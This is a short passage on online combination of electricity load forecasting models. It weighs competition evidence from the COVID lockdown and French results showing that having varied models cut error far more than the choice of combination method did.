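Such methods have also worked when demand changed abruptly. According to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021), two of the top three teams in a competition to forecast a city's demand during the COVID lockdown used online combination of models. This is weak evidence about the combination method, because a team's rank also depends on how good its models are.

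The two effects are easier to separate in the French results, where Gaillard and Goude split a method's mean squared error into the error of the best fixed mixture and the regret per round. Mixing the three models lowered the error by more than 100 MW, while the four online methods differed by at most 14 MW. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 MW. On this data set, having varied models mattered far more than the choice of low-regret method to combine them.
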